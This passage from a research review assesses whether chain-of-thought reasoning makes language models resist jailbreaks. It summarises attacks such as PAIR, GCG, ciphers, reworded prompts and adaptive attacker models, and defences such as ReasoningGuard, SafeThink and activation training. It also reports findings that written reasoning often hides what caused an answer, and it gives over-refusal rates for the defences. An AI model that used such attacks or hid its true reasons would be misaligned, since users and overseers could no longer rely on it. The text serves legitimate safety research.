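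All three alternatives were safer than normal reasoning, and ZeroThink was the safest. The researchers suggest that the models have a strong tendency to answer safely, that a long chain of thought can override it, and that still longer reasoning gives them a chance to correct the mistake. The results only partly contradict OpenAI's, because extending the reasoning beyond its normal length helped in both studies.

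The scoring also favored ZeroThink. *SafeChain* assessed the reasoning and the answer together, so a model that wrote no reasoning could only be marked unsafe for its answer. This matters a lot on StrongREJECT, where 22.4% of the R1 models' normal responses combined harmful reasoning with a safe answer, which was more than a third of all responses with any harmful content. On WildJailbreak, 8.1% of normal responses did so, about a sixth of those with any harmful content. A company that hides its models' reasoning wouldn't count many of these responses as failures.

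The Qwen3 comparison in *When Models Outthink Their Safety* avoids this problem because its judge assessed only the final answer. Turning the reasoning off made three models safer by 3 to 11 percentage points. So ordinary reasoning seems to make some open models less safe, but by less than a combined score might indicate.

Switching reasoning off also makes models less accurate, and many attacks still succeed. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, tested ZeroThink on reasoning models that accept images as well as text. The average attack success rate fell from 44.0% to 31.1%, but accuracy on a visual mathematics test fell from 63.5% to 54.4%. LessThink did slightly worse on both measures.

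A short chain of thought may be enough when the task is only to judge whether text is harmful. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) tested guard models, which are external filters, with and without reasoning. Response time increased by 34.9% with one sentence of reasoning and by 170.7% with unrestricted reasoning, but the longer reasoning brought little further benefit. Deciding how to answer an ambiguous question may well need longer reasoning.

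### Does extra reasoning help only models that are already robust?

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why extra reasoning helps in some cases and not in others. It starts from one of OpenAI's weaker results, in which attackers changed the pixels of pictures in ways that people barely notice but that mislead the model. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of these pictures, and the most reasoning tested reduced this only to 39%.

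The RICH hypothesis is that extra computation protects a model more when the parts of the attacked input resemble its training data. A model resists an attack by following some instruction, such as "ignore the text in this image". If the attack has distorted the input so badly that the model can't interpret it, reasoning about the instruction won't help. A model already trained on altered images can still interpret the input, so extra computation adds to the robustness it already has.

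To test this, the researchers compared three related image models with no, light or heavy training against attacks. The attacker used each model's internal numbers to adjust the pixels step by step until the model described an object as having the wrong shape, colour or texture. The researchers then added a defensive instruction with its key sentence repeated five times, as a crude way to increase computation. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed, first without the instruction and then with it.

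| Training against attacks | Large pixel changes allowed | Small pixel changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 → 7.4 | 5.7 → 7.0 |
| Light | 6.7 → 9.2 | 18.8 → 27.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 → 63.2 | no success in 100 steps |

The heavily trained model benefited most, as the hypothesis predicts. The lightly trained model gained eight steps when the attacker could make only small changes to the images, but fewer than three when large changes took them further from its training data.

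Because repeating a sentence isn't reasoning, McDonald and colleagues also asked the three models to classify 200 altered pictures with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model without defensive training, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the heavily trained one. The researchers count only the last two as real improvements because the first missed their strict threshold for statistical significance. But gains of 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points look more like a gradual trend than a sharp difference between models with and without defensive training. The result was stronger for a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, which gained substantially from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after the researchers had trained its image component to resist attacks.

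In another experiment, an instruction to ignore text in an image protected the heavily trained model only when the researchers also began its answer with a correct description of the image. Without that opening, the instruction didn't help any of the three models.

RICH could explain the difference between o1 and the R1 models, since OpenAI's safety training may have made disguised requests more familiar to o1. But every experiment on RICH used images, and text jailbreaks usually pose a different problem. Altered pixels can stop a model from recognizing a bird, whereas a role-play prompt is ordinary language that models often identify as harmful when asked. Most text jailbreaks are probably familiar enough already, and the outcome depends on whether the model considers safety in its reasoning. Gibberish strings and unusual ciphers may be closer to the image attacks. RICH therefore plausibly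 explains one kind of failure, but it doesn't yet explain the conflicting results on text.

### Inserting a moment of doubt

If models can recognise harm but don't act on it, a reminder at the right point in the reasoning might be enough. *ReasoningGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, ACL 2026) tests this idea by inserting a short reflection where the model stops restating the request and starts working on it. The method finds this point from the model's attention, a measure of how much each piece of text influences later ones. The reflection reminds the model to be responsible and ends with "should I even be answering this?" The method then starts ten continuations and keeps the one with the most attention to the inserted words.

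The table covers the final answers of one reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1-Llama-8B. The researchers counted answers to AdvBench requests only if they had the maximum harm score of 5, but they counted every SORRY-Bench answer that fulfilled the request.

| Attack | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, ReasoningGuard | SORRY-Bench, no defence | SORRY-Bench, ReasoningGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 22% | 0% | 75% | 16% |
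| GCG (optimised text) | 22% | 0% | 75% | 11% |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 42% | 2% | 91% | 52% |
| AutoRAN (hijacked reasoning) | 16% | 6% | 77% | 41% |
| Mousetrap (ciphers) | 74% | 10% | 86% | 25% |

The problem is nearly solved by the first measure, but PAIR still succeeds about half the time by the second. Although the two collections contain different requests, the counting rule probably explains much of the difference, because an answer can give real help without earning the worst possible score.

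In one published failure, an attacker asked for an educational framework about writing defamatory letters. The inserted question made the model consider harm, but the model replied that the request might be for educational purposes, which was the excuse the attacker had supplied, and wrote the framework.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the reflection with other sentences, so their study is especially useful for judging cause and effect. The scores below show the average harmfulness of R1-Llama-8B's answers to AdvBench requests, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5.

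| Inserted text | Average harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.60 |
| Full safety reflection | 1.00 |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 2.10 |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 2.56 |
| A remark about a good restaurant | 1.78 |
| A plan to follow the user's instructions | 1.98 |
| A plan to disregard safety | 3.04 |

The content of the reasoning clearly matters. A comment on the weather had no effect, the full reflection reduced harm to the minimum, and a plan to disregard safety made the answers worse. Surprisingly, a remark about a restaurant worked better than "Let's think about safety first". Perhaps any interruption can sometimes stop a model from continuing towards a harmful answer. With only 50 requests, some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

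### What the reflection costs honest users

The researchers' own results on XSTest's safe prompts, particularly those for the smallest model, don't support their conclusion that ReasoningGuard avoids exaggerated caution. The last column is the average score on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics.

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Fully or partly refused | Average test score |
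|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 2% → 36% | 4% → 46% | 71.6 → 67.5 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0% → 8% | 2% → 20% | 70.2 → 68.1 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 0% → 8% | 0% → 10% | 79.5 → 78.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0% → 6% | 4% → 22% | 82.1 → 80.9 |

Some other methods did worse. Thinking Intervention, which starts the reasoning with a statement that the model is helpful, respectful and honest, made R1-Qwen-7B refuse 50% of the safe prompts outright. Self-Reminder made it refuse only 6%, but gave much weaker protection against attacks.

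The position of the reflection also affects the balance. When Wang and colleagues put it at the very start of R1-Llama-8B's reasoning, the model was much worse at telling XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones. When they put it after the first sentence, the model distinguished them slightly better than with ReasoningGuard's usual placement, but fulfilled 45% of plain SORRY-Bench requests instead of 16%. It seems to help if the model has interpreted the request before the reflection, but the reflection must come before the model has gone far towards an answer.

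Refusal counts also don't measure how often the model answers less helpfully. When R1-Llama-8B was asked how to steal the show on stage, its reasoning after the inserted reflection included the innocent meaning but also a plan to avoid "negative connotations", and its answer gave blander advice about confidence and practice. The reflection appears in response to every request, even one to convert a number to base six.

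The extra computation is small by comparison. ReasoningGuard increased the time to generate each token by 5% on R1-Qwen-7B and 9% on R1-Llama-8B. On harmful requests, average token use for R1-Llama-8B fell from 1,019 to 791, probably because refusals are shorter than harmful answers.

### Steering only the first few steps

SafeThink (Ghosal and colleagues) uses an outside classifier to score each step of the model's reasoning. If a step scores below a safety threshold, the method discards it, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again. In the tests on models that accept images, the average attack success rate fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy in visual mathematics barely changed, from 63.51% to 63.46%. Answers took about 4% longer on average.

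Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a model forms its plan early and then fills in the details, so an early correction affects everything that follows.

When the researchers generated up to 20 versions of the next step without the phrase, even the safest stayed below the threshold, but with the phrase, two versions were enough to reach it. The classifier therefore couldn't have produced the result just by picking among the model's usual continuations. Inserting "Wait, think again" instead didn't work. A second look helped these models only when the phrase mentioned safety, which counts against the idea that longer reasoning makes models safer by itself.

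A model can still write a safety phrase without reasoning about safety. Starting every chain of thought with "Let's think about safety first" left average attack success at 31.8%. In one example, the model wrote the phrase and then began working out the most effective way to hide malicious software in a file.

The 5.3% is also low partly because of the scoring. As in *SafeChain*, harmful reasoning counted as a successful attack, and SafeThink discards reasoning that its classifier flags. The researchers chose the phrase using 500 samples from the same four benchmarks on which they tested it. They report accuracy in mathematics but not how often the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a classifier would be most likely to flag by mistake. A stricter threshold cut two models' mathematics scores by about four points, so unnecessary interventions do reduce accuracy.

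### Revising a draft against written rules

Unlike inserted reflections, which appeal to a general idea of responsibility, Align3 gives the model specific rules and has it revise its reasoning in stages. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The model first works out a response that meets the rules for being useful, then revises it against the safety rules, and finally checks it against both sets together. This order is sensible because a model that begins with the safety rules may settle on a refusal before it has looked for a helpful answer.

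Their benchmark, SpecBench, has 1,500 prompts and 103 rules across five settings, including children's stories and travel plans. It measures whether an answer is both safe and useful under the rules for its setting, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. In tests of 33 models, extra deliberation generally improved compliance with the rules, and Align3 improved the balance between safety and helpfulness with few extra tokens. These results are encouraging for developers who can write down what they want. They are less informative about attackers whose requests the rules don't clearly cover, and OpenAI's longer reasoning also failed on such requests.

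### Whether the written reasoning decides the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers have tested this mostly on multiple-choice questions. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed often on some tasks but rarely on others. Larger models tended to produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

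Other experiments test whether the reasoning leaves out causes of the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Reasoning models disclose such influences more often, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in prompts and examined cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

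These results apply only partly to refusals. A model may know the one correct answer to a multiple-choice question before it writes anything, but a request for help can have many acceptable responses, and the model often works out its response as it reasons. The written reasoning therefore has more opportunity to affect the response. The insertion experiments confirm that it can, since Wang and colleagues made the same model's answers safer or more harmful by changing a sentence or two in its reasoning.

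But they inserted those sentences themselves. A model may respond strongly to an unexpected interruption and still be little affected by the safety remarks it writes itself. The same caution applies to the "rubber stamp" objection, that reasoning only confirms a verdict already reached. If an interruption changes the verdict, then the verdict wasn't final, but the model's usual reasoning might still not have changed it.

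In *SafeChain*'s tests of the R1 models, safe reasoning was followed by an unsafe answer in 4% of cases on StrongREJECT and 12% on WildJailbreak. Unsafe reasoning was followed by a safe answer more often, in 39% and 18% of cases. The reasoning and the answer usually agreed, but this doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer, since the prompt could have determined both.

The evidence about hidden causes is more worrying for anyone who relies on reading the reasoning. If a model can follow a hint without mentioning it, it could also comply because of a flattering tone or a claim of authority and then cite education or curiosity as the reason. The invented excuses in self-jailbreaking may sometimes be explanations of this kind. A more direct test would be to remove only a model's own safety remarks from its reasoning and see whether it still refuses. Yong and Bach ran a similar test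 when they rewrote models' excuses for complying, and the result suggests that at least some of what these models write influences what they do next.

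## Tests by attackers who adapt to the defence

If a model's written reasoning helps decide its answer, an attacker who can influence the reasoning can influence the answer. Most studies of safety-aware reasoning don't test this. They use static attacks, which are prompts prepared in advance without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the prompt to get past the defence, using the model's replies or knowledge of how the defence works. In the most detailed adaptive test so far, training a model's internal activity gave better protection than training its written reasoning and answers.

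### Why prepared prompts can mislead

A model may resist a prewritten jailbreak because it has learned to recognise such prompts, without understanding the request any better. If most of the jailbreaks in its training data are detective stories, it can do well on a test full of detective stories by refusing them all. An attacker who notices this will use a different scenario. The risk is greatest when training and test prompts come from the same collection, as some of Safe Trigger's did.

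*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that attackers have repeatedly broken defences that held against a fixed set of attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares static and adaptive attacks for prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to divert the model from the user's task. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, was 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

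Static tests remain common because they take little effort to run and every defence faces the same prompts. Researchers have to rebuild an adaptive attack for each defence, and the failure of a weak attack is little evidence that the defence works. Testing reasoning models takes more compute, since each attempt can produce thousands of words. Researchers also have no agreed procedure for adaptive tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that one class of defences for AI agents still has no standardised, independent adaptive test.

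Two methods that train safety reasoning are partial exceptions. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, aimed three of their four attacks on TARS directly at the trained model. ("Adaptive" in the title refers to the model, which reasons for longer about ambiguous prompts.) One of the three, the optimised-text attack GCG, targeted only the start of the model's reasoning, because targeting the final answer would have taken too much computing. An attacker with more computing power might have done better.

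The other method, RECAP, trains a model to recover from bad reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*) first made four reasoning models continue from 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. The average share of safe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 58% to 37%. RECAP gives the model similar unsafe openings during reinforcement learning and rewards it for reaching a safe answer anyway. For some harmless requests, it starts the model with overcautious reasoning, so the model learns to recover from that too. Peng and colleagues report that the trained models withstood two adaptive attacks designed to defeat this self-correction. But the same team designed the defence and the attacks, so an outsider might have found a weakness they missed.

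| Defence | Method | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Prompt | None in the main experiment |
| Reasoning-to-Defend | Fine-tuning on labelled reasoning | None on JailbreakBench |
| Deliberative alignment | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on safety rules | None in OpenAI's first comparison, but 40 people later attacked o1-preview |
| Answer-Then-Check | Fine-tuning on private drafts | One attack, PAIR |
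| TARS | Reinforcement learning | Three of four attacks |
| RECAP | Reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning | Two attacks designed by its developers |
| Activation consistency training | Training on internal activity | An attacking model trained against each defended model |

### Training on outputs or on internal activity

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, May 2026) compared two ways to make a model treat a jailbreak like the plain request behind it. Both start with pairs of prompts, where each pair has a harmful request and a disguised version of it. Both rely on the model already refusing the plain version and teach it no new safety rules.

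In output training (BCT), the researchers record the original model's chain of thought and answer to the plain request. They then fine-tune the model to produce the same text when given the disguised version.

Activation consistency training, or ACT, needs no written answers. It looks at the last few pieces of text that the two prompts have in common, usually about six. These are standard markers that end the user's message and open the model's reply, so the model processes them just before it starts to reason. Training minimises

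L = Σ ‖h(trained model, disguised prompt) − h(original model, plain prompt)‖²

where *h* is the hidden state and the sum covers every layer and every shared position. Ding and colleagues had found that jailbreaks shift a model's hidden states towards those of harmless requests, and ACT trains the model to undo that kind of shift.

Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models on about 100 pairs each, plus 100 harmless requests to limit side effects. The static test used one prepared jailbreak for each of 98 new requests. For the adaptive test, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker then had up to 40 attempts at each of 100 requests, reading the replies as it went. The table gives attack success.

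| Model | Static: no defence | Static: output training | Static: ACT | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: output training | Adaptive: ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 0% | 4.5% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 51.0% | 2.4% | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 97% | 15% | 0% |

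Without a defence, GPT-OSS-20B looked fairly robust in the static test but showed almost no resistance in the adaptive one. Some of that difference arises because the adaptive attacker had 40 attempts instead of one. In the adaptive test, ACT did better than output training on four models and equally well on the fifth. On Phi-4, output training had done slightly better in the static test.

The success rates for adaptive attacks are probably too low. Against Qwen3-1.7B with output training, the attacking model succeeded on 36% of requests, while the prepared prompts succeeded on 51%. A good attacker would also have tried prompts like those, so the attacking model must have missed some weaknesses. Practice also helped the attacking model. Against Phi-4 with output training, it succeeded on 10 of the 15 requests it had trained on but only about 5 of the 85 new ones.

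### The cost in usefulness

ACT protected models better than output training did, but it lowered their scores more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. ACT lowered scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, or 5.0 on average, while output training lowered them by 0.4 to 2.4 points, or 1.7 on average. The loss of nearly eight points on GPT-OSS-20B is substantial, although Shah and colleagues call the two methods roughly comparable.

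The jailbreak defences were not tested for over-refusal, which is a more serious gap. ACT may have made the models more suspicious of odd phrasing rather than better at recognising hidden harm.

Usefulness collapsed only in a separate experiment, which tested the same two methods against prompt injection. Output training cut Phi-4's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%, and its MMLU score from 75.9% to 58.1%. With ACT, the scores were 66.8% and 73.3%. Output training with other settings preserved more of Phi-4's usefulness but made it less resistant to adaptive attacks.

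That experiment also produced the clearest example of a misleading static test. After output training, Qwen3-8B followed no more than 4.0% of the injected instructions on any of three static benchmarks, but an adaptive attacker with eight attempts succeeded 94.4% of the time. ACT reduced this to 59.3%, which is still not secure. On GPT-OSS-20B, a developer relying on static results would have chosen output training, which beat ACT on all three benchmarks. Under adaptive attack, however, the attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against ACT.

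### What this means for written reasoning

Wang and colleagues report in their survey that attacks aimed at the safety reasoning have succeeded against several reasoning models. Shah and colleagues therefore tested whether their defences depended on the reasoning. They took jailbreaks that the original model had answered and replaced each defended model's reasoning with the original model's, so that the defended model wrote only the final answer. The models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time. Most of the models trained on outputs followed the reasoning and complied.

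With ACT, the refusal seems to be set before the model writes anything, so misleading reasoning has less effect on it. Output training teaches a model to pair a refusal with the reasoning that normally leads to it, and the model can stop refusing when that reasoning is missing. Methods that fine-tune models on written safety reasoning could have the same weakness.

But output training is only a rough stand-in for those methods. It used about 100 examples of what the original model wrote, without safety rules or reinforcement learning. The study didn't include deliberative alignment, TARS or RECAP, and RECAP trains models for almost exactly this situation. The study is good evidence that imitating the reasoning behind a refusal can be fragile, but it doesn't show that all safety reasoning is fragile.

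*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also supports deciding early. It introduces PreSafe, which trains a model to make its safety decision before it reasons. Across six reasoning models, the PAIR attack succeeded on average 57.6% of the time without a defence, 37.0% with SafeChain training, 14.4% with Reasoning-to-Defend and 1.0% with PreSafe. With Reasoning-to-Defend, the rate ranged from 0% on Qwen3-8B to 39.5% on Qwen3-4B.

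An early decision could lead a model to refuse honest users, because it is close to the "rubber stamp" that Kim and Kumar blame for over-refusal. Shah and colleagues have some indirect evidence. They calculated the average change that ACT makes to a model's activity and added it to the original Qwen3-8B, without any training. At one strength, the model refused 61% of jailbreaks and no harmless prompts. At twice that strength, it refused every jailbreak but also 21% of harmless prompts. When the smaller Qwen3-1.7B refused 99% of jailbreaks, it also refused 56% of harmless prompts.

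Adaptive attacks can also defeat defences based on internal activity. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes several such defences that attackers bypassed using the model's internal numbers, including Circuit Breakers, against which attacks reached a 100% success rate. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test ACT against attackers with this kind of access.

### Nine attacks on one model

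Prompts that ask for safety reasoning have had less adaptive testing, but the September 2026 comparison by Mia and colleagues also measured attack success. They tested the 16 defences against nine attacks, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and only one answering model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and the researchers added manual checks. The table gives average attack success for some of the defences.

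| Defence | Kind | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.0% |
| Prompt Guard | Outside filter | 0% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the user's prompt | 0.7% |
| JBShield | Uses internal activity | 3.6% |
| Intention Analysis | Prompt asking for analysis | 4.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | Prompt asking for analysis | 6.2% |
| Self-Reminder | Prompt without analysis | 6.4% |
| Self Eval | Self-evaluation | 17.8% |
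| Erase-and-Check | Outside filter | 21.1% |

Intention Analysis tied for fourth place, Goal Prioritization came eighth and Self-Reminder ninth. Reasoning-based prompts therefore did much better than some filters and worse than others. But the top three defences refused between 33% and 100% of XSTest's safe prompts.

Asking the model for analysis protected it only slightly better than a plain reminder. Of 450 attempts, 19 succeeded against Intention Analysis, 28 against Goal Prioritization and 29 against Self-Reminder. Two of the nine attacks hardly worked even without a defence, so they couldn't help distinguish the defences. Mia and colleagues don't report revising the attacks for each defence, and doing so could change the ranking.

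### Raising the attacker's cost

Developers of these defences can argue that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Many people who try a jailbreak will give up after a few failures, and each failed attempt gives a company another chance to notice and block the account. By this standard, longer reasoning was a real gain for o1-preview because it doubled the number of attempts needed per success. ACT did far more for Qwen3-8B. An attacker who had got the undefended model to comply with every request failed on all of them against ACT, with 40 attempts at each.

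This argument is sound for casual misuse of a commercial service. It is weaker when one person finds a working prompt and shares it, because everyone else can then use it without repeating the search. It also has little force for openly published models, which an attacker can test in private without an account to lose. Automation is also making it easier to keep trying. The attacking model in the ACT study had only 7 billion parameters and was trained with about 1,800 attempts.

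A company can also combine a model that reasons about safety with a separate filter, so that an attack has to defeat both. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The most effective was GuardReasoner, which reasons in writing before it judges a prompt. It cut average attack success from 23.7% to 13.5%, but it was among the slowest.

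How well the filters worked against adaptive attacks depended heavily on the attack. GuardReasoner cut the success rate of an attack that mutates prompt templates from 49% to 1%. It made no difference against X-Teaming, which plans and revises a conversation over several turns and succeeded 91% of the time without the filter and 92% with it. X-Teaming's success rate against SelfDefend was 94% to 97%, and its lowest against any filter was 64%.

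A second defence adds less protection if it tends to fail on the same prompts as the first. In tests with DrAttack, which splits requests into parts, the model alone gave harmful answers to 10 of 100 prompts, and the GuardReasoner filter let 36 of the 100 through. If these failures were unrelated, about 4 attacks would have defeated both, but 8 did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that disguises that get past the model also tend to get past the filter. A reasoning model and a reasoning filter may be especially likely to fail on the same prompts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons found no single best defence and didn't test combinations systematically, so there is still little evidence about which filters work best with safety-aware reasoning.

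## Evidence from released models

Commercial models combine defences that researchers usually test one at a time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reasons before it answers, was trained against automated attackers, and runs behind several filters. It resists known jailbreaks far better than its predecessors and still answers nearly all harmless requests. OpenAI changed so much else at the same time that it is hard to tell how much reasoning about safety contributed to these results.

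### Jailbreaks and refusals in the GPT-6 family

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that reasoning lets the company's models follow specific safety policies, which makes them more helpful and harder to manipulate. The table gives OpenAI's results for Astra, two cheaper GPT-6 models and two older reasoning models, all without filters. Attacking models that were instructed to break earlier GPT models wrote the jailbreaks.

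| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology jailbreaks refused (high risk) | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology jailbreaks refused (severe) | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence jailbreaks refused (severe) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber jailbreaks refused | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
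| Severe biology requests answered safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

The jump from 5.8% to 97.3% exaggerates the improvement. The prompts were designed to beat the older models, which lowers those models' scores, and the same prompts are only static attacks against Astra. But half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Even if all of Astra's failures were in that half, it would still have refused about 95% of that attacker's high-risk biology prompts and 83% of its cyber prompts, so it hadn't just learned one attacker's style.

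OpenAI also used adaptive attackers that read the model's replies and changed their approach over several turns. A model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, but OpenAI's own searches still found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. The company then addressed these jailbreaks.

GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are also reasoning models, but most of the biology jailbreaks succeeded against them. OpenAI attributes Astra's high refusal rates to robustness training, which exposes the model to attacks, not to longer or better reasoning. That training may have taught Astra to reason better about disguised requests, or only to refuse them more readily.

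The results for harmless requests are mixed. OpenAI reports that, across its general tests, Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer legitimate ones. In biology, though, refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, while unsafe answers to severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards and found a larger increase. The system blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%. A biology student could therefore find Astra less helpful than its predecessor even if most users find it more helpful.

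A model can refuse more requests and still be easier to jailbreak. Luna was easier to jailbreak than Astra in every category, although it refused more harmless biology requests. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI introduced safe completion in all its GPT-5 models. The model now judges its answer instead of judging the request and then either complying or refusing. It should give as much help as it can without including anything the safety rules forbid. If a user asks why a pesticide is poisonous and how to make it stronger, the model could explain the symptoms and first aid but leave out how to make it stronger.

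This shifts the model's reasoning from the user's intent to the content of its answer. The model often can't tell whether the person asking is a farmer or a poisoner, and an attacker can claim any motive. It has a better chance of judging whether a particular paragraph would be dangerous in the wrong hands, because it can examine the paragraph. Answer-Then-Check, which has the model review a private draft, uses the same idea.

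OpenAI reported in 2025 that safe-completion training improved safety on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, made the remaining failures less severe and substantially increased helpfulness. OpenAI ran controlled experiments as well as comparing production models, so its results are better evidence about the training method than a comparison of two products alone would be.

The approach judges each answer separately, so it won't reveal harm that builds up over a long project. OpenAI warns that users may combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions or accounts, into something harmful. This is one reason the company also monitors whole conversations and accounts.

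Later models have not always been more robust. Promptfoo, a company that sells AI security testing, cites OpenAI's scores on a StrongREJECT jailbreak test in its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*. The scores fell from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI described a regression in some cases involving illicit activity.

Partial help also complicates the measurements. SecureBio's test counts an answer as a refusal if it doesn't substantively address the prompt, even if it politely gives other information. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that the answers not counted as refusals varied a lot in risk. Astra's answers to the 17.1% of harmful requests it didn't refuse are therefore not all dangerous.

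### Familiar requests in unfamiliar words

Most leading models now refuse openly harmful requests, but they often comply when the request is disguised, as models did in laboratory studies. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models from the major American, Chinese and European developers. Standard harmful prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time, but the same requests succeeded 55.14% of the time after a model reworded them in unfamiliar styles. (The abstract gives 55.75% as the overall rate.) The attacks needed only one message and no adjustment to the model being tested.

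The table gives attack success on the reworded prompts for some of the models. The last column covers only requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Model | All reworded prompts | Weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.6% | 60.0% |
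| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 3 Max Thinking | 63.8% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 88.9% |

A chain of thought isn't enough to make a model resist jailbreaks. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than Llama 4 Maverick, an ordinary chat model, and Qwen 3 Max Thinking did about the same as Maverick. The developer seems to matter much more. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable Anthropic model in the test, had a jailbreak success rate of 25.5%, about a third of the rate for Google's most capable model.

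The absolute rates may be too high. Three open models judged each answer by majority vote, with instructions to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. The judging prompt included only the answer, so they couldn't check whether it fulfilled the original request. They did pass 96% of the answers to the plain prompts, but most of those were probably simple refusals, which are easy to label. Some categories are also less alarming than weapons. The highest success rate, 69%, was for specialised advice about elections.

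Every prompt in the test was harmful. Claude's low rates could mean that it identified the hidden requests, that it tends to refuse strange prompts in general, or both. Testing harmless requests in the same styles would have helped to separate these explanations.

An earlier comparison, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar drop using established jailbreaks. The table shows the share of safe answers.

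| Model | Standard safety tests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% |

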